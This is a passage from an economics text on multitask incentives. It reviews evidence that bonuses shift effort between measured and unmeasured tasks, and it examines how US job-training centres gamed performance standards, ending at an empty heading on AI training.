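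4. **Can agents explain the scheme back to you?** If they describe the average rate and leave out the risk, expect them to neglect the harder task.
5. **How much rides on one draw?** It has to be enough for agents to want insurance, but not so much that good people leave after a bad one.
6. **Who makes the draw, and when?** Choose someone with nothing to gain from the result, hold the draw after the work is done, and let agents check it.
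7. **How will you know whether it worked?** Keep some agents on published weights and compare the weaker of the two results in each group, since a scheme meant to balance effort can succeed while the total falls.

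## Testing whether effort has moved: experiments and field studies

As the example of the teacher showed, an employer can't tell from results on the rewarded task alone whether effort has moved.

A valid test needs a change in the reward for one task, preferably one that affects only some people, for reasons unrelated to their work. Otherwise a busy season or a new machine could explain the results. The test also needs a record of the unrewarded task that agents don't expect anyone to use. If workers in a clock factory know that an inspector can trace each faulty clock to its maker, they have a reason to take care even when no bonus depends on quality. A study of that factory may correctly find no loss of quality, but this is little evidence of what would happen in a factory where nobody checks.

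Such records are rare, because researchers have to see something that the employer can't.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got round this problem by hiring their own inspectors. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions in five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers packed clocks and GPS attachments, wedged parts into clock modules, or did other jobs that need little training. The factories counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5 percent of the goods, and did not record who had made them. The researchers' inspectors checked every item, in a separate room or while the workers were off duty, and recorded each worker's defects hour by hour. The workers did not know about the inspectors or the experiment.

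A session typically lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers recorded normal work. On the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter thanking them for their hard work. On the third day, the two halves swapped. In one session, the target was 700 clock parts an hour, and each part above that earned 0.2 yuan. In another, the bonus added about 40 percent to the average worker's pay for the day.

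Workers who received the letter of thanks produced 9.4 percent more than on the first day, and workers with the bonus produced 25.6 percent more. Without the letter group for comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole 25.6 percent increase to the money, instead of the difference of 16.2 percentage points.

The next table compares the bonus with the letter of thanks. Some of the factories normally paid a flat hourly wage and others a piece rate.

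| | All workers | Flat-wage workers | Piece-rate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output per hour | +16.2% | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Change in defect rate | +72.4% | +97.0% | +48.5%, not significant |
| Average defect rate with thanks only | 1.23% | 2.37% | 0.123% |
| Average defect rate with bonus | 1.63% | 3.16% | 0.125% |
| Hours at or above target with thanks only | 37% | 51% | 23% |
| Hours at or above target with bonus | 59% | 87% | 31% |

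The changes in the first two rows are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. Taken literally, a figure of 97.0 means that defects rose by 164 percent. But about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny amount to every defect rate before taking logarithms. This makes a change from no defects to one look like an enormous proportional increase. The researchers report that their conclusions hold for other added amounts and for the plain defect rate. The averages in the middle rows are easier to interpret and probably safer to quote. They show defects rising by about a third among flat-wage workers.

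The letter of thanks gives some evidence that working faster does not by itself cause more defects. Flat-wage workers who received it produced 21 percent more than on the first day, with no clear rise in defects once the analysis allowed for differences between workers. But they worked even faster with the bonus, so defects may increase only near top speed.

The bonus moved effort away from quality, but it may still have been worthwhile. If each unit can have only one defect, then for every 100 units that flat-wage workers made without the bonus, 2.4 of them defective, they made about 134 with it, 4.2 of them defective. That is 34 more units and 1.9 more defects. Leaving aside the bonus itself and the workers' extra effort, the result was a net loss only if a defect cost more than about 18 times the value of a unit. A badly folded instruction sheet costs much less than that, but a faulty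 burglar alarm might cost more.

### Why piece-rate workers responded so little

In an article with the same title, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) conclude that workers trade quality for quantity, but that the effect is statistically significant only for those on a flat wage. Their explanation is that extra effort becomes steeply harder as people approach their limit. Piece-rate workers were already close to it, so a further bonus raised their output only slightly and lowered quality only slightly. In the model, these workers were already taking less care before the experiment began.

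This is plausible, and it fits the fact that the letter of thanks had no clear effect on piece-rate workers either. But another explanation is possible. The model assumes that everyone offered the bonus passes the target, while piece-rate workers passed it in only 31 percent of hours (last row of the table). A worker who expects to make 600 parts when the target is 700 earns no bonus for making 610. Hong and colleagues found similar results when they left out workers who never reached the target, but their sample still included workers who reached it only occasionally.

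The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus left piece-rate workers' quality intact. Compared with the first day, their defects rose by an estimated 31 percent on the logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −57 to +119, which includes the flat-wage workers' 97. For each additional 1 percent of output, the estimated rise in defects was larger for piece-rate workers (3.8 percent against 1.7), though much less precise. The factories had also chosen their pay systems to suit their products, so the two groups differed in more than pay. The manager of a piece-rate factory can reasonably conclude that adding a bonus may achieve little, but not that it would be harmless.

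All of this happened within a day or so of each worker receiving the offer, and the workers knew the bonus would soon end. Under a permanent bonus, the loss of quality could be smaller, because people can rush for a day in ways they couldn't keep up for a year, or larger, because they would have time to learn where they can take less care without anyone noticing.

### Neglect within the rewarded category

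The flat-wage workers moved effort as the two-task model predicts when tasks are substitutes, but customer-service agents in a more recent experiment responded differently. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (August 2026) describes a six-week trial in the live-chat operation of one of the world's 100 largest companies. The company offered a bonus for resolving cases it classed as difficult. Agents handled several chats at once and received cases at random, so they could not choose the promising ones.

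| Type of case | Bonus? | Customer satisfaction | Repeat contact about the same issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "difficult" cases | Yes | +5.8% | −3% |
| The hardest of these | Yes | −24.3% | +1.1% |
| "Easy" cases | No | +8.5% | −6.7% |

Some of the rewarded work got worse and the unrewarded work got better. The simple model predicts the opposite for tasks that compete for time.

The proposed explanation for the neglect of the hardest cases is that agents give priority to cases they think they can resolve. Because the bonus is paid only for a resolved case, an extra ten minutes is worth the bonus multiplied by the increase in the chance of success. With a $5 bonus, ten minutes that raise the chance from 50 to 80 percent are worth $1.50. On a nearly hopeless case, the same ten minutes might raise it from 2 to 4 percent, which is worth 10 cents. The company's single "difficult" category therefore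 contained two tasks with very different expected pay for the same effort. The neglect of the hardest cases is ordinary effort substitution if they are counted as a separate task with an incentive strength close to zero.

The improvement in easy cases is harder to explain with the model. If all chats take up the same limited time, the easy ones should have suffered too. Agents may have settled them quickly and properly to free time for the difficult cases they could win, which would make the two kinds of work complements. Another possibility is that a bonus makes people more alert in general.

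More able agents and those with heavier workloads sorted their cases more sharply. A company that tests a bonus in a quiet month may therefore see much less neglect than it will in a busy one. The averages for difficult and easy cases both improved, so a company that looked only at those averages would have missed the customers who were served worst.

### Doctors in Quebec

Effort should also return to neglected tasks when the reward for the measured one falls. A reform in Quebec came close to testing this. Until 1999 most specialist doctors there earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. The government then let hospital departments switch, by unanimous vote, to a daily payment plus fees that averaged 41 percent of the old ones.

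*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) used data from 1996 to 2000 to compare 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who did not. The number of services came from billing records, and the hours came from a yearly survey by the doctors' professional college. The college had no part in setting their pay, so doctors had little reason to misreport their hours.

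| Activity | Paid before? | Paid after? | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billable services | Full fee | Reduced fee | −6.2% |
| Hours seeing patients | Only through fees | Daily payment and fees | −2.6% |
| Hours teaching and on administration | No | Daily payment | +7.9% |
| Hours on research | No | No | −14.7% |

The rise in teaching and administration is weak evidence of substitution, because the daily payment now covered those activities. Research is a better test because neither system paid for it, and time spent on it fell by about 45 minutes a week once the alternatives became better paid.

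Services fell by a larger percentage than the hours spent on them, so the average time per service rose. Dumont and colleagues put the increase at 3.81 percent in the published abstract. (The manuscript gives 3.58 percent, which is what one gets by subtracting the two percentages instead of dividing.) More time may mean better care, though doctors could also have spent it between patients. The increase disappears when general practitioners are the comparison group, since services and hours then both fall by 3.9 percent. They are a poorer comparison, though, because their working hours were already on a different trend before the reform.

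Doctors who switched had billed less than their colleagues even before 1999. Dumont and colleagues dealt with this by following the same doctors over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between them. They also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1998 and found no effect, as they should have. The results still describe doctors who chose the new system, whose incomes rose by about 8 percent, and might not hold for those who voted against it.

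### Professors who leave

A scheme can move effort away from a task without lowering the average quality of that task if people can leave. De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, used a natural experiment that gave professors stronger incentives to do research. They moved effort from teaching to research, as multitask theory predicts, but the stricter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave. Good researchers tend to be good teachers, so those who left were on average weaker teachers too. De Philippis concludes that the overall effect on a university's teaching is ambiguous.

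The two effects can cancel. Suppose a department has ten professors, and students rate eight of them at 4.0 and two at 3.0, for an average of 3.8. After the change, the two weaker teachers leave and each of the other eight drops to 3.8. The department's average is still 3.8, although everyone who stayed teaches worse. A test for substitution therefore has to compare the same people before and after the change. A university deciding whether to keep the scheme should also count the departures, because a change in staff can be part of the benefit. The auto-glass company in Lazear's study gained partly from the workers whom piece rates attracted.

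### Changing what supervisors can see

Effort can also move when the bonus stays the same and supervisors get better information. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Each branch's bonus pool depended on its profits, and the branch manager divided it among the staff by personal judgement. In 23 of more than 250 branches, the bank gave managers exact figures for each employee's contribution to profit and told them to divide the pool accordingly. The bank grouped similar branches and drew the 23 at random from these groups.

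In Manthei and Sliwka's model, a manager with limited time judges each employee's total contribution most accurately by watching the most profitable work most closely. Suppose that loans are twice as profitable as savings plans and that the manager has three hours to observe each employee. If an hour of observation is about as noisy as the luck in an employee's results, the manager does best to spend 2 hours and 20 minutes on loans and 40 minutes on savings plans. Employees then have 70 percent of the incentive to sell loans that they would have if the manager had exact figures, and 40 percent of the incentive to sell savings plans. If the manager has twice as many employees to observe in the same total time, these shares fall to 57 and 14 percent.

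Exact figures should therefore help most in large branches and with less profitable products. The results roughly matched this prediction. In larger branches, profits rose by more than 5 percent, mainly through products that had previously made up a small part of sales. In small branches, where everyone sells everything, sales of these products also rose, but sales of the core products fell significantly. Employees who had been selling loans because their manager noticed those sales apparently shifted some of that time to other products. Larger branches could divide the work between people, which limits this substitution.

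The bank's staff also seem to have delayed sales until managers could see who had made them. They began arranging more customer appointments as soon as they heard about the new system, but profits rose only after it started. Using the last month before the launch as a baseline would therefore have overstated the system's benefit.

Extra information does not always help, because it may measure the wrong thing. Dadon and Zultan (2023), in *Missing the forest for the trees*, tested this with 166 students in a laboratory. In each round, a "worker" had one minute to add up sets of three two-digit numbers, and could skip a hard sum by submitting any answer. The "manager" earned money only from correct answers, and decided how much bonus to pay after seeing a score. Half the time, the score was the true number of correct answers. Otherwise, it was a random number between 1 and an upper limit, which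 was 7 in one condition and the number of answers the worker had submitted, right or wrong, in the other.

With the fixed limit, a wrong answer added nothing to the expected score and a correct one added half a point. With the limit that depended on quantity, a wrong answer added a quarter of a point and a correct one three quarters, so workers could raise their expected scores by submitting wrong answers.

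When Dadon and Zultan removed quantity from the score, workers submitted fewer answers and got more of them right, as predicted. When they added quantity, workers submitted more answers, but the number of correct ones did not fall. Perhaps workers who had learned to pick out the easy sums kept doing so. Either way, the experiment provides stronger evidence that removing a misleading measure helps than that introducing one does harm.

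Effort can move without any change in pay. Manthei and Sliwka describe a study by Iwan Barankay of furniture salespeople who sold several firms' products. When one firm stopped telling them how they ranked against each other, its sales rose, because salespeople had been responding to bad rankings by shifting their effort to other firms' products.

### Studies that find nothing, or the opposite

Many studies find little or no substitution. Hong and colleagues review several of them and call the results mixed, with weak evidence of a trade-off at best. Some of these results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) studied American health plans that paid for quality of care, and found no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. If a reward doesn't increase effort on the rewarded task, there is no reason to expect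 less effort elsewhere.

Experiments with teachers pose a greater challenge to the theory because teaching was Holmström and Milgrom's leading example. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved pupils' results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. Rewarded and unrewarded tasks may be complements, as when better reading helps with every subject. The unrewarded measures may also have closely resembled the rewarded ones and left out qualities such as curiosity.

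For *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, Fryer and Holden (2012) gave financial rewards to pupils, parents and teachers in fifty Houston schools. According to Hong and colleagues, the rewards harmed unrewarded work only among low-achieving pupils. To explain this, Fryer and Holden suggest that people who try harder also find out how good they are, and that those who do worse than they expected may give up. The standard model leaves out this effect, though Fryer and Holden acknowledge that other explanations also fit their data.

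Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues hired people for short jobs and found that those on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than those on a flat wage, the opposite of the usual prediction. The likely reason is that workers were unsure how well the employer could assess their work and took the offer of a piece rate as a sign that it could do so closely. According to Dadon and Zultan's summary of the same experiments, paying for quantity did reduce quality when workers did not have that uncertainty.

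### Which explanations hold up

Whether anyone can see the neglected task seems to matter most. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor paid referees of an economics journal to send in their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not get worse. Their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier run a similar bonus experiment in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Lazear's windscreen fitters had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense.

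In each of these comparisons, some other difference could explain the result. Making recommendations is a different task from writing reports, and the two factory experiments involved different jobs. A decisive test would use a single job and tell a random half of the workers that inspectors could trace defects to them.

**Repeated dealings** do not explain much by themselves. Quality fell among the workers in Fujian, who were regular employees with jobs to keep, but rose among Al-Ubaydli's temporary workers. A long relationship probably protects quality only if the employer can find out who neglected it, so this explanation depends on the previous one.

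Existing incentives may explain the difference between flat-wage and piece-rate workers, but the missed targets and wide margins of error make that comparison weak. The evidence for incentives on quality itself is clearer. In *Incentive Spillovers in the Workplace*, Bulte, List and van Soest (2021) used an artificial workplace to test bonuses framed as something workers could lose. Workers put more effort into the rewarded task, but quality fell if the contract did not mention it. They put no less effort into later tasks, so the bonus did not seem to tire them out.

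Complementary tasks can produce a null result or a gain. This is probably why British family doctors recorded more unrewarded facts about the patients in their bonus scheme. The effects of complements and substitutes can also offset each other in an average, as with the live chats.

It is easy to underestimate the problem of **low statistical power**, which means having too few observations to detect a real effect. A standard rule of thumb is to inspect 16·p·(1 − p)/d² items in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in a defect rate, where p is the average defect rate and d is the change. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,900 items per group. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 percent, which could still matter to a maker of burglar alarms, takes about 82,000, and more if some workers are consistently more careful than others.

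Florian Englmaier and colleagues made piece rates more prominent to harvest workers, who then picked more, but two papers that cite the study describe its effect on quality differently. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2014 version, report no significant effect, while Manthei and Sliwka, citing a 2016 version, report that quality declined. When an estimate is close to the threshold of statistical significance, nearly the same numbers can be described as "no effect" or "harm", so the size of the estimate and its margin of error are more useful than whether it was called significant.

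The theory predicts best under the conditions it assumes. Quality fell when flat-wage workers faced a strong reward for quantity and believed that nobody could trace their mistakes. Other studies often find no shift of effort from unmeasured to measured tasks, which suggests that many workplaces don't meet those conditions, often because someone monitors the work.

### Checking a scheme that is already running

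An employer that already pays a bonus usually has no records from before the bonus began and no workers without it to use as a comparison. It can still test whether effort has moved by changing the bonus rate for some workers and examining work that nobody has yet checked.

1. **Set the limit first.** Work out how large a loss on the neglected task would cancel the gain on the rewarded one. For the flat-wage workers in Fujian, that depended on whether a defect cost more than about 18 units of output.
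2. **Find a record that staff have no reason to prepare for.** Goods in storage, closed case files and repeat complaints are good candidates, as long as they show who did the work.
3. **Check what staff have a right to know.** The German bank needed the agreement of its works council, which represents employees, and got it for a pilot. If secret checks are illegal or would destroy trust, tell staff that outsiders will sample their work and that managers won't see names. Staff may then take more care than usual, so treat any loss you find as a minimum.
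4. **Begin recording before you announce the change.** Otherwise work that people have postponed or brought forward will distort the comparison.
5. **Change the rate for a random half, then swap.** Send the other half the same message without the money. If colleagues share work, choose whole teams or branches at random instead of individuals.
6. **Look at the rewarded task first.** If it hasn't moved, find out how many people could realistically earn the bonus before concluding anything about the other tasks.
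7. **Follow individuals.** Report the change among those who stayed separately from the effect of people joining and leaving.
8. **Divide the rewarded work by difficulty.** Look for the customers, pupils or repairs that offer the least chance of a bonus, and check busy periods separately.
9. **Compare the whole margin of error with your limit.** If the limit lies inside it, collect more data before declaring the scheme safe.
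10. **If quality has fallen, try making it traceable before cutting the bonus.** Tell a random half of the staff that the employer can now see who did each piece of work. If their quality recovers and output holds up, the employer can keep the bonus without having to put a price on quality.

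## Performance standards in US job training programmes

From the early 1980s, the US Department of Labor repeatedly revised the bonuses it offered to local agencies that trained poor and unemployed people for work, when it found they were shifting effort the wrong way. Its mistakes are unusually easy to follow because it also paid for a large randomised experiment on the training's effects.

### Who the programme served and what it rewarded

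The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 created the largest federal training programme of its time for disadvantaged workers. More than 620 local agencies, known as training centres, ran it and offered classroom trade courses, subsidised training with employers, basic education and help with job searches. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) explains that 90 percent of trainees had to be economically disadvantaged, which mostly meant people on welfare, on food stamps or with very low family incomes. The budget covered less than 3 percent of those who qualified, so the centres had a lot of choice about whom to train.

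The Act was meant to raise trainees' employment and earnings. The ideal measure of a centre's work would be the difference between what its trainees went on to earn and what the same people would have earned without training. Nobody can observe the second amount, and estimating it is slow and expensive. The Department's experiment covered only 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the Department instead measured whether trainees had jobs when they left and what those jobs paid. These measures were distorted (out of line with what the principal values) from the start, because they recorded trainees' employment and wages rather than how much training had raised them.

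In *The JTPA Incentive System*, Courty and Marschke (2011) describe the rules in 16 states between 1987 and 1989. Seven measures counted in 1987, four for adults and three similar ones for young people. The adult measures were the share of trainees who had a job on leaving, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those with jobs, and the centre's spending per trainee who got a job.

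Each centre had to meet a numerical standard on each measure. For employment, the Department started from a level that three quarters of centres had recently exceeded, then adjusted it for the local economy and the kind of people enrolled. On one sample worksheet, the adjustments lowered the standard from 62.4 to 56.6 percent, mainly because the hypothetical centre served more black trainees and more welfare recipients than average.

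The states decided how to award money for results. Indiana paid nothing unless a centre met every standard, while Minnesota required five of the seven. Many states, including Georgia, paid the whole award for meeting the standards and nothing extra for exceeding them. Illinois paid more for better results, up to 40 percent above the standard, and New Jersey ranked its centres against one another.

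The average award added about 7 percent to a centre's budget, and the largest added nearly 60 percent. Very little of this money reached the staff. The rules allowed centres to spend up to 30 percent of an award on pay, but only three of 30 administrators in one survey said they did so. Managers had other reasons to want the awards, which funded more training and which local politicians liked to boast about.

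### Choosing when to close a case

A trainee's result was counted on the day the centre closed the case. Centres needed some freedom over that date because training has no fixed end: a caseworker may add a second course or some help with job hunting. The programme before the 1982 Act set no deadline for closing cases. Some centres kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee, because an open case could not count as a failure. The Department therefore made centres close any case after 90 days without services.

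That still left room for a simple strategy:

1. If the trainee has a job on the last day of training, close the case at once. Waiting is risky, because about a quarter of such trainees were no longer in the same job three months later.
2. If the trainee has no job, keep the case open and close it on the first day of work.
3. If 90 days pass without a job, close the case and accept the failure.
4. When the programme year ends on 30 June, decide which year each remaining failure should fall in.

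In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) used records from the 16 centres in the experiment to test whether centres behaved this way, and found that on average they did. According to the summary in Heckman and colleagues' book, 47.0 percent of trainees had a job when training ended and 58.3 percent had one when the centre closed the case. The extra 11.3 percentage points came from real jobs, but a centre that picks its own date can count every job a trainee finds in the 90 days and ignore every job a trainee loses, so the higher figure overstates how many people were working at any one time.

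The fourth step depends on the yearly threshold. Suppose the standard is 60 percent and the award is all or nothing. On the last day of June, a centre has closed 100 cases that year and has ten people who recently finished training and have no job. If J of the 100 had jobs, the centre can close at most J/0.6 − 100 of the ten cases and still meet the standard.

| Trainees with jobs among the 100 | Rate if the centre closes all ten cases | Cases it closes in June | Rate it reports | Award |
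|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 63.6% | 10 | 63.6% | Yes |
| 63 | 57.3% | 5 | 60.0% | Yes |
| 55 | 50.0% | 10 | 50.0% | No |

The centre in the middle row wins its award by waiting until July to record five failures. The centre in the bottom row cannot win this year, so it records all ten failures now and carries none into the next year.

The records fit this pattern too. Centres closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner if training had ended in the last three months of the programme year, and sooner still if the centre was far above or far below its standard. Caseworkers might keep cases open out of concern for trainees, but that would not explain why the timing depended on how the centre stood against its standard.

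A fixed payment for each trainee placed would remove the reason to move failures between years, just as a plain commission stops salespeople from holding back sales. Centres could still use the 90 days to wait for a trainee to find a job.

#### What the timing cost

Courty and Marschke found that training suffered when centres timed their cases to improve their figures. If centres had only rearranged their paperwork, the Department could have raised the employment standard by 11 points and lost nothing. But trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that timed their cases most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short suddenly in June, and people in training that month gained less from it. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the figures took up time that staff would otherwise have spent on training.

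The comparison between centres is the weaker part of this evidence, because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and watch its figures closely. The June results are harder to explain that way because they concern the time of year rather than the type of centre, but people who train in early summer could differ from other trainees.

### Choosing easier clients

Measuring trainees' outcomes rather than their gains from training also affects whom a centre wants to enrol. Suppose one applicant has an 80 percent chance of a job without training and 85 percent with it, while another would go from 30 percent to 50. The first applicant is better for the centre's figures, but training raises the second's chance of a job by four times as much. Critics call favouring applicants like the first "cream skimming". The adjusted standards only partly discouraged this, because they allowed for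 characteristics such as sex, race and welfare receipt but not work history.

Because the measures were averages, a centre that ran out of promising applicants could also protect its score by training fewer people. Mississippi responded by paying centres that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets.

Cragg (1993), in *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor*, looked for selection of trainees by comparing states that made centres pass many standards to win an award with states that required only a few, using data from a long-running national survey of young Americans. Cragg estimated that, in areas with low unemployment and weak state incentives, a young black man who had dropped out of school was 2.8 times as likely to be in training if he had worked for 10 percent of the time since leaving school as if he had worked for 60 percent. Where incentives were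 strong, he was only 2.3 times as likely. Stronger incentives therefore shifted training places towards people with more work experience.

This did not happen in states where a centre that narrowly missed its standards could appeal by citing unexpected difficulties. The ratio in those states rose from 2.9 to 3.3. Centres that could explain a bad year risked less by taking on difficult clients.

#### Whether the selection did harm

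Selecting easier clients is wasteful only if they gain less from training. If training raised everyone's earnings by the same amount, the total gain would not depend on whom the centres chose.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a paper with the same title as the later book, used the experiment to find out who gained from training. The 16 centres had randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could enter the programme or to one that had to wait 18 months. The experiment shows the range of earnings in each group, but not what any one person would have earned in the other. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith therefore assumed that training did not change people's ranking, so that someone at the 30th percentile of earnings with training would also have been at the 30th percentile without it. The gain at each percentile is then the difference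 in earnings between the two groups at that percentile.

For adult women, the gain was zero in the bottom fifth, where people earned nothing over the 18 months in either group. The gain was positive and roughly constant from the 20th percentile to the 90th, and larger in the top tenth. The results for men were broadly similar. Picking the more employable people within the middle band would therefore have changed the total gain very little, while a rule that sent all the training to the bottom fifth would have wasted much of it.

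Heckman, Heinrich and Smith also compared groups that staff could identify by employment status, schooling, welfare receipt and time since the last job. Women on welfare gained somewhat more than other women, so avoiding them slightly reduced efficiency. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more than other men, so favouring them slightly increased it. Most of the other differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the efficiency gains or losses from selection were small, though they acknowledge that some of the estimated differences were large and that their samples could not rule out substantial losses. The comparison also does not account for any differences in training costs between the groups.

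Cragg's results make selection look worse. He estimated that trainees with little experience gained about $2,100 a year more than experienced ones. But he measured gains by comparing each person's earnings before and after training. People often enrol just after their earnings fall, so part of the later rise would have happened without training. The randomised comparison avoids this problem and deserves more weight.

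Applicants, as well as staff, influenced who got trained. In the 2011 book, Heckman and Smith trace the path from eligibility to enrolment and find that applicants' choices, and whether they had heard of the programme, explained much of the difference between groups. Heckman and colleagues think popular discussion has overstated the problem.

This does not settle whether the selection was fair, because the Act promised training to "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" it, and the people who can benefit may not be the ones who need it most. By 1988, nine of the 16 states were paying centres to enrol groups such as high school dropouts and older workers, which is a direct way to protect clients whom the main measures discourage centres from enrolling.

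### Early results and later gains

Heckman and colleagues also used the experiment to check whether the early results that the scheme rewarded, such as having a job on leaving or 13 weeks later, predicted training's effect on employment and earnings. The link was weak, and better early results sometimes went with smaller later gains. Even these later gains were measured over only 18 months, or 30 months for some of the sample, which is a small part of a working life.

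One reason for a perverse link is that good training often leads to more training. Someone who finishes a basic course and then enrols at a community college has no job 13 weeks later, but may earn more for decades. The scheme counted a return to full-time school as a success for young people but not for adults.

The weak link between early results and the gain from training helps to explain why selection did so little harm, because a centre that chooses clients by their likely early results is choosing almost at random with respect to the gain. The weak link is a more serious problem for the rest of the centre's work, since the time staff spend on raising the early figures may achieve nothing for trainees. Higher figures also give the Department almost no information about which centres to copy.

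### Quick placements and longer courses

By the late 1980s, federal investigators believed that rewards for early employment had led centres to shift effort from training to helping trainees find jobs quickly. The average trainee stayed only about five months. Officials blamed two features of the scheme: it recorded results on the day a case closed, and it rewarded centres for spending little on each trainee who found work. The Department replaced the closing-day measures with ones taken 13 weeks later and dropped the cost measure.

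Heckman and colleagues report a 2002 study in which Marschke separated the effects of the two changes. The follow-up measures seem to have worked as intended, since centres moved towards more intensive kinds of training that raised long-term earnings. Dropping the cost measure led centres to provide more classroom courses in a trade, which were the longest and most expensive service. But these courses raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training did, so average gains fell.

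This is good evidence of substitution, because the mix of services changed when the rewards did. It also shows that an outsider can correctly see that a reward has shifted effort but misjudge whether the shift was harmful. Officials had assumed that longer courses were better.

The follow-up measures led training centres to adopt new practices. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke telephoned the staff of the 16 centres, and administrators at 11 of them answered questions about the 13 weeks. Nine said that they now kept track of former trainees or their employers during that period. One centre called people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and arranged counselling for those without a job. Others paid for childcare, transport or work clothes, or urged employers to be patient. The centres ended this contact and support after the 13th week.

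Some of these services may have done lasting good, because a person who gets through the first three months in a job may well stay. But their abrupt end suggests that the centres timed them to the measurement date. The survey does not show what staff gave up to make the calls, so it is weaker evidence of substitution than the change in courses. It also relies on a few administrators' memories.

Courty and Marschke later proposed a more general test, which the 2011 book describes. As with AT&T's lines of code, a measure may be a fair guide to good work only until a reward depends on it. If centres are gaming a measure, its correlation with the true gain should therefore fall after the reward begins. Courty and Marschke found some evidence of this when the follow-up measures were introduced. The test needs good data on the true gain before and after the change, which few organisations have.

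### Four decades of revision

| Date | New rule | Problem that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1982 Act | Results count when a centre closes a case | Centres kept failures open for up to three years |
| 1982 Act | Centres must close a case after 90 days without services | Centres chose the best day within the 90 |
| Phased in from 1988, complete after 1992 | Results count 13 weeks after closing, and cost no longer counts | Centres supported trainees until week 13, and expanded the least effective courses |
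| 1998 Act, in force from July 2000 | Results count six months after leaving, with a new measure of earnings before and after | Investigators still found centres choosing clients with the standards in mind |

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 opened basic services, such as job-search help, to everyone and kept the more intensive training for people who could not find work without it. States now had to calculate results from unemployment insurance records, which centres could not easily alter. The law added surveys of trainee and employer satisfaction. It also shifted federal awards to the state level, rewarding states that met their targets, and a state that failed two years running could lose 5 percent of its grant.

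Some of the changes created new problems. States negotiated their targets with the Department, whereas the earlier scheme had mostly set them by formula. Officials also wanted results to improve every year, which gave managers a reason to start from a low base. The measure of earnings before and after training was closer to the law's aim than any earlier one, but it credited centres with a recovery in earnings that many trainees would have made anyway, and the Department later dropped it. In 2002, federal auditors concluded that the need to meet performance levels might be the driving factor in deciding who received services.

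The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 replaced the 1998 law. It measures employment twice, in the second and fourth quarters after a person leaves, and adds a measure of the skills people gain during training. It also requires a statistical model to adjust the targets for local conditions. Under the regulations of 2016, a person's exit date is the last day of service, which officials set only after 90 days without further service. A centre can therefore no longer wait for a trainee to find a job and then choose that day as the exit date.

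Courty and Marschke see the changes up to 1998 as a process of trial and error. Managers learn from daily work how to influence a measure, and designers in Washington find out only afterwards. On this view, nobody can tell how easily people will game a measure until it is used. Courty and Marschke accept that learning may not fully explain the changes. For example, companies that sold classroom courses had lobbied against the cost measure.

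The 90-day rule was open to gaming for about a decade before the follow-up measures fully replaced the results it governed. Courty and Marschke suggest checking employment on a random date within a long window, which would give centres a reason to care about employment throughout that period.

### The case for keeping the standards

Performance standards based on a distorted measure can still be better than none, provided that they move effort in roughly the right direction. Without standards, centres would still have had aims of their own. Heckman and colleagues point out that city and county governments often ran the centres, so staff might face pressure to serve groups that local politicians favoured. Staff might also work less hard without standards.

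Cragg provides the most direct evidence that it did. He estimated that, for trainees with the same experience, the yearly rise in earnings was $1,100 to $2,700 higher in states with strong incentives than in states with weak ones. When he allowed for the shift towards people who gained less, the total gain was still higher under strong incentives.

The estimate is uncertain because the difference was not statistically significant and the earnings data covered only 382 trainees, some of them from the programme before 1982. Cragg also treated a longer list of required standards as a stronger incentive, but Courty and Marschke note that a long list may discourage centres from trying at all. His study makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the standards did more good than harm.

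The standards also produce results faster and at lower cost than the experiment. A manager can use this year's employment rate to plan next year, while the experiment reported long after the staff and courses had changed. Even a rough measure can help a centre notice that one of its courses places nobody. These are reasons to collect the figures, but they do not require paying centres for good results. Payment gave centres a reason to choose their reporting dates, which made the figures less useful to everyone.

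The findings on early results and later gains are a stronger argument against large awards than against modest ones. Centres responded to whatever the Department measured, so larger awards would have improved the measured results further, but there is little reason to expect that trainees would have gained more. Modest awards limit that risk, and the average award was fairly modest.

The Department could also have used experiments to check its measures. At $21 million, an experiment is far too expensive for judging every centre every year. Spread over seven years, though, it comes to $3 million a year, while federal spending under the 1998 law was $4.4 billion in 2007. A small permanent experiment, rotating among a few centres, would cost a tiny fraction of that budget. It could have warned officials about the classroom courses before they removed the measure that limited those courses.

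## Modelling AI training as a multitask problem

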